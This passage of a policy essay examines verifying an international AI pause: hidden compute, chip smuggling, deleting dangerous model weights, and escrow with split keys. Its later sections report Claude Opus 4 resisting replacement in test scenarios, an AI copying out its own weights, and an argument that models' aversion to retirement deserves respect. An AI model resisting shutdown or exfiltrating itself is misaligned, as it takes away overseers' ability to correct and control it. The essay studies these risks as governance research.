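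Small data centres are another source of doubt. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites of less than 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Even when Epoch has analysed a site perfectly, it may not know who uses the site. But Epoch works largely from public information and satellite images, while a government that signed the deal could demand sales records from Nvidia and its competitors. Epoch's difficulties are therefore weaker evidence about what inspectors could find than about what outsiders can see today.

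Plan A and the MIRI draft disagree most about research. Plan A would publish nearly all of it so that everyone could check how companies train their models, but a covert project could read it too. To limit what such a project could gain, Plan A restricts progress in algorithms and gets most of its progress from adding chips, which don't spread as easily as ideas. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, objects that this piles up "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, companies could quickly use the extra chips to race. Plan A answers that each side would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal, but this would shift some of the risk back to the day the agreement ended.

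### The case that cheating pays

antra, the contributor to Anima Labs who opposes a pause, believes that no verification system would be good enough. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra argues that the reward for cheating is enormous for anyone who wants power, and that AI delivers it even if nobody else ever learns of the project.

According to antra, national security officials generally expect treaties to make cheating inconvenient rather than to end it. That is enough for most weapons, since a rival gains little from a few hidden missiles, but not for AI if one hidden project can overtake everyone else. antra also thinks that there is already a huge amount of untracked computing power, that the threat of regulation would push more chips onto the black market, and that a ban on training could hold for three or four years at most.

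Suppose a violator gains *V* if it succeeds and loses *L* if it is caught. Cheating is worthwhile on average if the chance of getting caught is lower than *V* / (*V* + *L*). If *V* is ten times *L*, inspectors need a 91 per cent chance of finding the project before it finishes to deter cheating. With a 50 per cent chance of detection per year, that requires a breakout time of 3.5 years. If *V* is 100 times *L*, it requires 6.7 years. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a breakout time of two to three years would not deter a government that expected AI to decide who dominates the world.

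The calculation may even overstate how effective inspections are, because it assumes that a violator gains nothing until the project is finished. If antra is right that covert AI is useful before then, a project can be worthwhile for the violator even if inspectors eventually shut it down.

One good reply is that much of what a state might want from AI is hard to hide. It could use a secret model for espionage, but others would notice if it used one to build a robot army or double the size of its economy. Another is that the claim about untracked chips conflicts with the Plan A estimates, which are rough but come with a method, while antra was chatting informally and gave no figures. The worry about the black market still seems sound, because owners who expect a government to seize their chips have a reason to hide them. A government would therefore do better to register chips before it announces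 a pause.

If the other side responded to a discovered project by destroying the violator's data centres, *L* would be much larger than the loss from sanctions, and a lower chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. Making that threat believable without starting a war is difficult, and neither proposal has an entirely convincing way to do it.

### Chip shortages and smuggling in China

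China is the most likely open rival if it stays out of a pause, and the state US officials would suspect first if it joined. Its companies are short of chips. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, although Chinese models are not far behind. *Compute Forecast*, a projection that cites Epoch AI's data, puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 11 per cent, lower than the 15 per cent in the 2025 *Blueprint*. The same projection shows the share returning to about 15 per cent by 2031.

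The most direct evidence of a chip shortage comes from comments to investors by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, which leaked in July 2026. Transformer reported that he said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model, and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. Huawei expected to make 750,000 chips that year for all of China's AI companies, so DeepSeek alone would have needed more than a quarter of them. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years.

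Liang had some reason to blame chips for his company's position, but he was not speaking to a US audience, and his account agrees with what US officials say. China could not hide the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, the Plan A team's estimate for a covert project, if it had to rely on Huawei's 2026 output. But that estimate is for 2029, when the team expects the world to have far more chips.

Smuggled and rented chips make up for part of the shortfall. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow it to buy. He said the company had either smuggled them into China or used them remotely in Thailand. During a pause, an inspector could find a rented data centre through its owner's records, but nobody has a record of smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National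 Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) had called for stronger measures against smuggling a year before Kratsios's statement.

Two bills before Congress would help with a pause, even if their sponsors have no interest in one. The Remote Access Security Act would stop Chinese companies from renting US chips through the cloud. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to verify their location, which would make them harder to use in a covert project.

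A pause by the US alone could ease the shortage. If US companies stopped training, they would need fewer chips, and owners of data centres in other countries would look for new customers, most obviously companies that were still training. Unless the US had first closed the gap in its rules on remote access, some of the computing power its companies gave up could go to the rivals it was trying to stay ahead of.

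## Deleting dangerous models

Deleting the dangerous models that a late pause leaves behind would prevent anyone from stealing, misusing or building on them. A government can easily order this, and an honest developer could probably do most of the work in days, but confirming that the models are gone is much harder.

People who say that a model is gone may mean any of three things:

- the developer has deleted every copy it controls;
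- no copy remains anywhere;
- other people, including rival governments, can check that no copy remains.

An honest developer that kept good records can be fairly sure it has deleted all its own copies, although it may overlook a backup or a researcher's test version. An AI expert told Fortune (2023) that companies can easily bring a deleted model back, because other digital copies are likely to exist. A stolen copy may also remain elsewhere, and the developer may not discover the theft for years.

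### Why nobody can yet verify deletion

Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The weights fit on a portable drive, and training leaves many copies and checkpoints, so a developer has many chances to keep one. He argues that even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would not rule out a hidden copy. Someone could still extract the weights with a *side-channel attack*, which uses physical signs such as a chip's power use to work out what the chip is processing.

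The developer is best placed to keep a hidden copy. Security measures normally protect a company's secrets from outsiders, but inspectors checking a deletion have to suspect the company itself, which had sole control of the hardware before they arrived. Even an honest developer can't show a rival state that it has no hidden copy. Barnett concludes that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments should at least monitor its developer's inference and watch for weights leaving the developer's systems. Even that may fail if a copy left before the monitoring began.

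Several kinds of evidence could still make a claim of deletion more believable.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | How many checkpoints the developer saved, and where | Copies nobody logged, and logs the developer altered |
| Storage inventory | What is on every declared drive | Drives missing from the list |
| Proof of erasure | That one drive no longer holds the weights | Every other drive |
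| Network records | That no copy left over the monitored connections | Copies that left earlier, or in someone's bag |
| Chip monitoring | That nobody is running the model on the monitored chips | Copies in storage, or running elsewhere |
| Inspections | That there was no copy where the inspectors looked | Everywhere else |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | That somebody knows of a hidden copy | A copy known only to one or two loyal people |

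Proof of erasure is the most rigorous of these. An inspector fills a drive with random data and then asks for all of it back. If the drive returns every byte, it had no room to keep anything else. This works only if the inspector knows the drive's true capacity and can prevent the random data from being stored on another machine. It also can't rule out copies of the model on other drives.

The people who keep training logs can falsify them. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a way to remove particular documents from a model's training, and it records each run with *hashes*, short codes that change if anyone alters the file they came from. The paper warns that this can't catch a malicious operator who controls both the file and its recorded hash. A developer would have to give the hashes to somebody else during training, because an operator who handed over the log only after a deletion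 order could have forged it.

### Recent work on related problems

Researchers have made progress on checking what enters and leaves a data centre, what its chips are doing and which model answers users, but none of this is enough to confirm that a model has been deleted.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world, which compute hashes of everything that passes. An auditor can later pick any of the traffic and demand the original data, which is checked at a separate facility so that neither side has to expose its secrets. A gateway device also removes hidden signals, such as messages coded in the timing of data packets. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months. If inspectors installed such a system before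 a training run, it could give good evidence that the weights had never left over a cable. It would be much less useful if they installed it on the first day of a late pause, because it can't record what left before then.

Other researchers measure the electric current that GPUs draw. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports that a program trained on these measurements told training apart from inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for families of models it had not seen before. This could help inspectors notice someone running or retraining a model that was supposed to have been deleted, but not someone keeping a copy on an unplugged drive, which draws no current.

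Cryptography can help show which model a company is using. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way for an operator to prove mathematically, without revealing the weights, that the model in service is the one from which it removed certain information. The paper calls this guarantee "verifiable use" and treats physical deletion of the earlier weights as "out of scope", noting that secure deletion often needs trusted hardware. A company could therefore prove that every answer to its customers came from a harmless model while still storing the dangerous one.

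An inspection that finds nothing may do little to reassure a rival government that a model has been deleted. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival has kept a copy, and that inspectors would find such a copy one time in five. If they find nothing, the government should lower its estimate only to 26 per cent. If inspectors who would find a copy nine times in ten found nothing, the estimate should fall to 4 per cent, but nobody knows how to search a large country for a portable drive that well.

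Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret that many people share. If 50 people know of a hidden copy and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. If only two people know, the chance is 4 per cent. A state would need many people to run the model for a large research project, but it could keep a copy for emergencies with only a few.

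### Chemical and nuclear disarmament

Governments have destroyed dangerous stockpiles before and let inspectors check. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. In July 2023 the US destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. This took decades and cost many billions of dollars, but the inspectors could weigh what went into the furnaces.

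Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had much better evidence about declared weapons than about hidden ones. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Four years later, investigators from the UN and the convention's own inspectorate concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Inspectors checking that a model had been deleted would face the same problem with undeclared copies of its weights. The problem would be worse than with nerve agent, because a country that hid a single copy could make as many more as it liked.

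South Africa is the more encouraging case. It built six nuclear bombs, took them apart around 1990, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed them only in 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have made. Their estimate was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared.

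That method depends on uranium being scarce. A plant can make only so much in a given time, so any missing material shows up in the accounts. Copying weights uses up nothing, so the accounts would look the same whether a developer had made ten copies or eleven. South Africa also wanted the world to believe it and gave the inspectors wide access. A rival that still feared losing an AI race might refuse that access. The more useful lesson is that a developer that wants others to believe it should call in inspectors before it deletes anything. South Africa dismantled its bombs and destroyed many of its technical documents before any inspector arrived, which made the checking harder.

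Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic that governments could verify an AI agreement. He thinks that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. But he mainly considers AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count much as they count missiles. His conclusion supports checks on who is training or running a large model, but it doesn't extend to finding a stored copy.

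### What deletion achieves if a copy survives

Deletion can be worthwhile even when nobody can prove it was complete. Each copy that a holder actually deletes is one fewer for thieves to find. Once the model is out of service, nobody can collect new answers from it for distillation. A violator without a copy would have to pay to train a replacement, which inspectors might notice.

The four holders in the earlier example each face a 5 per cent chance of theft a year, which gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one theft over five years. If all four receive an order to delete the weights, but each has an independent 20 per cent chance of secretly keeping a copy that remains just as easy to steal, the chance of at least one theft over those five years falls to 17 per cent.

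On these illustrative numbers, there is still a 59 per cent chance that at least one of the four has kept a copy, and the holders most willing to cheat are the ones that still have the model. Deletion therefore protects better against thieves than against the holders.

### The cost of training the model again

The cost of replacing a deleted model falls as algorithms improve. If the original training cost *C* and the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a replacement costs

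*C* / *r*<sup>*t*</sup>

at unchanged prices for computing power. Barnett cites estimates of *r* from 3 to 60. The table assumes, for illustration, a model that cost $1 billion to train. The slowest rate represents a pause that also restricts research on algorithms.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | $667 million | $444 million | $296 million | $132 million |
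| 3-fold | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million | $4 million |
| 10-fold | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million | $10,000 |

At the 60-fold rate, the replacement would cost about $280,000 after two years and just over one dollar after five. That rate is unlikely to last five years, but even the threefold rate would turn a project for a very large company into one that many small companies could afford. The training run also becomes easier to hide as it shrinks. If training the deleted model took 1,000 times the computation a treaty allows in one run, the replacement would fall below the limit after 6.3 years at the threefold rate and after three years at the tenfold rate. Deletion therefore delays a replacement for longer if the pause also slows research.

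The figures in the table apply to a violator who has to start training from the beginning. If someone kept a checkpoint from 90 per cent of the way through, finishing the training with the original methods would cost about $100 million on the first day. A deletion order that covered only the finished model would therefore achieve little.

### Data, code and what the staff know

Developing a model for the first time costs more than the final training run, because the developer also pays for experiments that fail. Suppose the $1 billion model needed another $2 billion of experiments. A developer that deletes the weights but keeps its notes, code and data can repeat the run for $1 billion, whereas a newcomer might have to spend most of the $3 billion.

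Destroying the code and data as well would make rebuilding the models more expensive, but it would also do more damage, because developers use much of the same code to run and improve models that a pause would allow. Code is also even easier to hide than weights because it takes up far less space, and deleting it would not remove what staff remember. The research limits in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues are a more practical way to deal with staff knowledge, because they restrict what researchers may do with it.

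Some of the data is a better target for deletion. A collection of training exercises in breaking into computer systems is useful mainly for making another model that can break into them. Saved answers from the deleted model are also dangerous, because people could still train a new model to imitate them (distillation). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that countries could also agree on dangerous knowledge to filter out of the training data for any replacement. It expects the filtering to be moderately easy but harder to verify, perhaps by re-running parts of the training.

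US regulators have some experience writing deletion orders that cover more than a single file. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces model deletion to the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica. The Commission's orders require companies to delete unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm that "originated, in whole or in part" from it. Similar wording in an order about a dangerous model could cover its checkpoints, its fine-tuned and compressed versions, and student models trained on its answers.

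Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, thinks the wording goes too far. He calls it a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company would have to destroy a model even if the unlawful data were a tiny part of its training and contributed nothing to its value. An order against a dangerous model could be too broad in the same way, because people post the model's answers online and almost any later model trained on text from the web would have learned a little from them. The order would need to set a minimum, such as training on a large collection of the model's answers. Wilf-Townsend would have courts weigh how culpable the company was, how much harm each side would suffer and whether a milder remedy would do. These questions make sense for dangerous models too, although a blameless developer may still have a model that is too dangerous to keep.

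The precedent is weak in other ways. When he wrote, no court had ruled on model deletion and no US statute specifically authorized it. The Commission wants to stop companies from profiting from misconduct, so an overlooked backup that nobody uses does little harm, but one overlooked backup of a catastrophically dangerous model could defeat the purpose of the order. US courts can also punish the companies the Commission deals with, whereas no court has comparable power over a state that lies about deleting a model.

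### A proposal to destroy GPT-6 and Mythos 5.1

A September 2026 essay on breakout time suggests, as a "gut instinct", that governments destroy the weights of some existing models, including at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Its author doesn't think GPT-6 can improve itself without help but expects it to speed up AI research drastically. The author thinks a pause would still be possible if GPT-6 were kept, but would leave less room for error. The essay also suggests that if someone later leaked a better training method, the body in charge of the pause should consider destroying the next strongest model too.

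According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Governments therefore couldn't destroy the public version and keep the one for vetted users. Destroying only the models the author names would also leave their immediate predecessors, such as the original Fable 5, which is less than three months older than Fable 5.1.

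The author acknowledges that even a much wider order could push developers back no further than the strongest open-weight model, which the author estimates is six to eight months behind the leaders. Epoch AI puts the average gap at four months. Deletion could therefore set developers back by at most four to eight months of progress at the usual pace. That may still be a lot if AI speeds up research the most in the last few months before a dangerous model. Deletion would be worth more if governments had stopped open releases earlier.

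### The case for keeping the weights

Deletion would end research on the models that researchers most need to understand. If a model has behaved dangerously, they may want to find out why before anyone trains another like it. They could study a weaker model, but it might not have the same problem. A reader of Häggström's blog suggested keeping such a model offline for a fixed period of study and then deleting it. That would allow some of the research, but someone would have to guard the model until it was deleted.

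Deleting the models would also deprive defenders of their best tools, including Mythos 5.1. In a July 2026 letter quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, more than 70 companies argued that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. The companies were defending open weights, and many of them have a commercial interest in those, but their argument also applies to deletion if an attacker already has a stolen copy.

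In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons: some users are attached to particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, models may behave badly to avoid replacement, and models might have interests of their own. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list of current and retired models, still included the promise in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, would go further and have someone else take over the weights if the company closed.

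Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights has no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. In *On model weight preservation*, Olle Häggström imagines a Claude model that has been on sale for some time when people discover that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because somebody could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. He argues that Anthropic should break its promise in that case and shouldn't have made it. His example is plausible because a developer usually learns what a model can do only after months of use. A government order to delete the model would presumably override the promise, but a company that had made the promise might resist the order or delay complying.

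Anthropic calls the possibility that models have interests its most speculative reason. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 tried to avoid being replaced, mostly by ethical means but sometimes by harmful ones when it had no other option. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, written on behalf of Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) says that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement. She takes this aversion seriously out of respect for the models and because she fears that ignoring it will make future models less trustworthy. Retirement normally takes a model out of service without destroying it, so on her view deletion would be more serious.

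It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because models learn from text by people who fear death and could produce such statements without experiencing anything. Starlight herself says newer models object less. She suspects this is a sign of damage, but it could also mean that developers have trained them to talk about the subject differently. Even someone who thinks models may have interests could accept deletion to prevent a catastrophe, as many people accept other serious harms for that reason. Häggström objects more strongly to keeping weights to avoid provoking a model, because he thinks nobody should build an AI that people have to appease. A developer can also reduce the danger of provoking a model by stopping all inference before it announces the deletion. Weights on a disk can't do anything by themselves, although other models still running might.

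The most serious objection to deletion is that it rewards cheating. If two rival states each keep a dangerous model, neither has a great advantage, and both would be safer if both deleted theirs. But if one deletes its model and the other hides a copy, only the cheating state still has one, and the honest state has to spend months or years retraining before it can respond. Neither can verify what the other has done, so each has a reason to keep a copy in case the other does. States might therefore agree more readily to stop using their models and keep one locked copy each than to delete them permanently.

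## Escrow and international custody

Two governments that can't verify each other's deletions might agree to put their most dangerous models in *escrow* instead, where an independent third party holds something for two or more others and releases it only on agreed terms. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines escrow as a way for the US to make its promises about powerful AI credible, though it deals with resources in general rather than with weights. A dangerous model in escrow could not run until agreed conditions held or enough key-holders consented. It would remain available for research, defence, or use if the agreement broke down.

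### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who can open the file | Who can run the model | What a rival state has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked storage | The developer | Nobody, until the developer changes its mind | The developer and its government |
| National custody | One government | That government, if it chooses | That government |
| Shared key | Any large enough group of key-holders | Nobody, until such a group agrees | That too few holders will collude |
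| International body | The body's staff, under its members' rules | The body, for approved work | The body, its staff and its host country |

A developer can lock up its own model quickly and without anyone's permission. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving people access to weights only when they need it and only for as long as they do. Many people need access during normal development, but a stored model could require only a handful.

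In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes a strong form of national custody, in which the US government runs a single project to build advanced AI. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to block new training runs or wider permissions for the project's AI systems. Another team would plan how to respond if the weights were stolen. She takes no position on whether the US should run such a project.

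Locked storage and national custody both protect against outside thieves, but neither would reassure a rival state much, because the same people hold the file and the key. Escrow and international custody are meant to solve that problem.

### Splitting the key

Several states can share control of a file through *secret sharing*, a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. It divides a secret into *n* pieces, called shares, so that any *k* of them recover the secret and fewer than *k* reveal nothing. For a model, the secret would be the key that encrypts its weights. Splitting the key is much easier than splitting the weights, because a 256-bit key is 32 bytes and the weights may take up a terabyte.

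*Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) sets out the mathematics. Applied to a model, it would work like this:

1. A computer encrypts the weights with a random key, *s*, and erases the unencrypted copy.
2. It treats *s* as a number and picks *k* − 1 other random numbers. Together they define a polynomial, *f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> and so on, up to the power *k* − 1. All the arithmetic is *modulo* a large prime number, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by that prime.
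3. The first holder receives *f*(1), the second receives *f*(2), and so on. The computer then erases *s* and the polynomial.
4. To open the file, *k* holders combine their shares. Just as two points determine a straight line, *k* points determine this polynomial, so a computer can work out *f*(0), which is the key.

Suppose the secret is 5, the prime is 17, three shares are needed, and the polynomial is 5 + 3*x* + *x*<sup>2</sup>. The five holders receive 9, 15, 6, 16 and 11. The first three holders can recover the secret by taking three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third. That gives 27 − 45 + 6 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. If only the first two holders cooperate, they learn that the secret is one less than the third share, modulo 17. But that share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too.

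The computer that creates the shares has access to the whole key, as does any computer that later combines them. The holders therefore need to inspect these computers together and destroy them afterwards, or use a method in which no computer ever has the complete key. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026), which concerns factories that share data, notes that splitting the power to decrypt reduces the need for a single trusted party but requires more communication and extra steps.

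### A three-of-five lock

Suppose five governments hold one share each of the key to a file, and any three shares can open it. Ten different groups of three could then do so. The file can still be opened if two shares are lost, but not if a third is lost. A thief who bribes or coerces three holders gets the key, and three holders who refuse to cooperate can keep the file shut.

The table compares this with other thresholds. For illustration, it assumes that each holder has an independent 20 per cent chance of giving its share to the same thief during the pause, and a 10 per cent chance of losing it for good.

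| Shares needed | Groups that can open the file | Lost shares it survives | Corrupt holders who can open it | Chance of theft | Chance that nobody can open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 31 | 4 | 1 | 67% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 26 | 3 | 2 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 6% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring three of five shares is a reasonable compromise if the holders are independent, but three of them could be close allies, depend on the same great power, or store their shares on devices from the same company. Holders can reduce the risk that someone steals enough shares over time by regularly replacing all the shares and erasing the old ones, because an old share doesn't work with new ones.

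*Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) notes that more important participants can also receive more shares. Suppose the US and China get two each, three other countries get one each, and recovering the file takes six of the seven. The US and China must then both agree, along with at least two of the others. But either power can veto recovery, or make it permanently impossible by destroying both its shares.

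### Controlling a model in use

Secret sharing controls only the release of the key. Once three holders have opened the file, the weights are in a machine's memory, and its operator could copy them. If the holders agreed to a week of vaccine research, they have no way to take the weights back when the week ends. Secret sharing may be enough while the weights are in storage, but when they are in use, the hardware also has to hide them from the operator and run only jobs the holders have approved.

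One part of this already exists in an early form. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a system from OPAQUE, a security company, that keeps weights encrypted until a machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions. The machine requests a one-time challenge from a *key broker*. Its chips then sign a statement that includes the challenge and a measurement of the software they are running. The broker checks the signatures and, if everything matches, sends the key in a form that only that software can read. Five governments could replace the single broker, with each releasing its share of the key only after its own check.

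OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel chips. The public test version uses made-up evidence and skips the check on the GPU, so passing it doesn't show whether the exchange works on real hardware. Even on real hardware, if an attacker has extracted a chip's signing key, the broker can't tell the attacker's signature from the chip's.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, call for a stronger device, a *secure weight module*, that would store the weights and do all the computing inside a sealed, tamper-resistant case. It would have no operating system and could only run the model. They think such modules could help with international verification, but expect the complete device to take several years. Leading firms estimate that the tamper resistance alone would take 18 months to four years. Even a perfect module would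 not stop people from training a new model on the original model's answers.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that current hardware can protect weights, citing a system that runs a company's model in a protected part of a customer's own device. Much of the disagreement is about who the attacker is. Current chips may well stop an ordinary customer, but a custodian has to worry about a state that owns the building and can take the machine apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists repeated security flaws in SGX, Intel's version of this protection.

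The states could also avoid putting the whole model in one place. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes *model splitting*, in which each party holds a different part of the weights, so the model runs only if all of them take part. However, a party could try to retrain the missing parts. Other methods compute directly on encrypted data, but they are still far too slow for a frontier model.

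### Proposals so far

Little has been written about custody of AI weights. The closest proposal is *model locking*, which Al Ramiah and colleagues include in their 2025 plan for governing computing power. AI chips would encrypt a model's weights during training. Researchers could train and test the model, but nobody could use it outside approved environments unless an oversight body granted a key. Locking does not limit how dangerous a model may become, so Al Ramiah and colleagues would combine it with limits on training.

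Other proposals would share control over training rather than over existing models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests chips that start a large training run only after every required party has signed for it. As of April 2026, nobody had built a prototype, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and it was unclear what should happen if one party didn't respond. Scher (2025) proposes a treaty in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that, like the MIRI draft agreement, would create a body to inspect training, not one to hold models.

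Two proposals for allied projects go further towards running models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a US-led partnership train a frontier model, which licensed organisations in each member country could fine-tune and sell access to. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) calls for a coalition of allies to study what enemies could do with the most advanced AI, partly by building dangerous models itself. Neither proposal is meant to reassure a rival. There still seems to be no detailed plan for the US and China to hold finished models under shared keys.

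### Copies made before custody began

A government could put a model into escrow but keep a duplicate on a portable drive, and nobody can yet verify that it hasn't. Giving the custodians working copies would make this problem worse. Barnett writes that even if a developer shared weights with only a small group, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them further. The custodians should therefore receive only shares of the decryption key, not the weights.

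Escrow still leaves an honest state better off than deletion does. If China were caught running a hidden copy, the key-holders could release the American model, and the US would have it back within days instead of retraining it for months. China's lead would then be much shorter, and the US would have less reason to hide a copy of its own.

This works only if the cheating state can't block the release. In the three-of-five lock, any three of the other four holders can open the file without it. In the seven-share version, China could veto the release of the American model. A possible solution is to give each state's model a separate lock, which opens only if the owner and two of three neutral countries agree. The owner then can't take its model back alone, and the rival has no vote. However, a great power desperate to rearm might still win over two neutral countries.

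Model locking would prevent any unencrypted copy of a model from leaving the chips. But it needs new chips, and developers would have to be using them before they trained the dangerous model, so it can't help with a model that already exists when a late pause begins.

### A single store that attracts thieves

An international vault holding several countries' most dangerous models would be one of the most valuable targets in the world. The best protection is to keep the keys somewhere else. A thief who copies an encrypted file can't decrypt it until three holders give up their shares of the key. The custodians can also keep copies in several countries, so that a fire or a missile doesn't destroy the only one. If each model has its own key, a thief who gets one key can't open the other models.

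Fewer stores also mean fewer chances of theft. In the earlier example, having one holder instead of four cut the five-year risk from 64 to 23 per cent. A single store would lose this advantage if its greater value to thieves raised its risk above about 19 per cent a year. A successful thief might also get four models from it instead of one.

The reply is much weaker if the custodian also runs the models. The weights then have to be readable inside a working machine, perhaps every day, and the site needs the strongest security available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping weights in a few places whose security another party can check. The strongest protection takes years to build, so an international body could start by just storing the weights and begin running models only when the hardware was ready.

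### Disputes over use, and the smallpox stores

Companies and their governments currently decide who may use a dangerous model. A commentary in UN Today criticises Anthropic for choosing, without international oversight, about 40 technology firms and institutions to receive Claude Mythos Preview. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* predicts that both powers will restrict other countries' access for economic and strategic reasons as well as for safety.

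An international body's rules would have to settle these disputes, including those over research that serves both defence and attack. A rival could hardly distinguish the work that Zelikow and colleagues propose from a weapons programme. A veto for every member would prevent abuse, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that it would also give each member enormous power.

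The smallpox virus shows how long such a dispute can last. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two authorised stores. One is at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. The other moved from Moscow to the Vector institute in Siberia in 1994. WHO teams inspect both, and a WHO committee reviews proposals for research with the live virus.

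In 1996, WHO's member states agreed that both stores should destroy their virus by June 1999. They then postponed this to 2002, and in 2002 allowed research to continue without setting a new date for destruction. Supporters of keeping the virus said scientists needed it to test drugs and vaccines, and the US did approve a smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in 2018. Opponents said the stocks were a needless danger to everyone else. Destroying the stocks would achieve less now than it once would have, because in 2018 Canadian scientists published their method for building horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by mail.

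No known case of smallpox has come from either store since they became the only authorised ones, so limited custody with outside review can work for decades. This arrangement has a worse record on hidden copies. In 2014, workers found forgotten vials from the 1950s in a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health, and two contained live virus. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox by the tonne for weapons while it was hosting one of the authorised stores. WHO supervised the stores' contents, but each host government kept control of its own store.

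The useful part of this arrangement is the review committee. Members could agree in advance on a short list of permitted work, approve each project separately and share the results with everyone at the same time. If they disagreed, the AI model would stay locked. That default would frustrate researchers, but it is the safest one when the members don't trust one another.

### A host state that seizes the store

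Any site that stores models is in some country, and that country's government can send in the police. Governments can also act quickly, as the US did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and the order covered even its own foreign employees. An international body in California would have been just as exposed unless US law protected it.

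If the host seizes an encrypted model file, it cannot read the contents as long as it and its allies hold fewer key shares than are needed to decrypt it. Copies abroad would stop the host from denying the model to everyone else. If the host seizes a machine running the model, its access to the weights depends on whether the hardware erases them before its engineers can reach them. *Demonstrating Restraint* also mentions that whoever controls an escrow might destroy its contents, which is another reason to keep copies of the encrypted file in several places.

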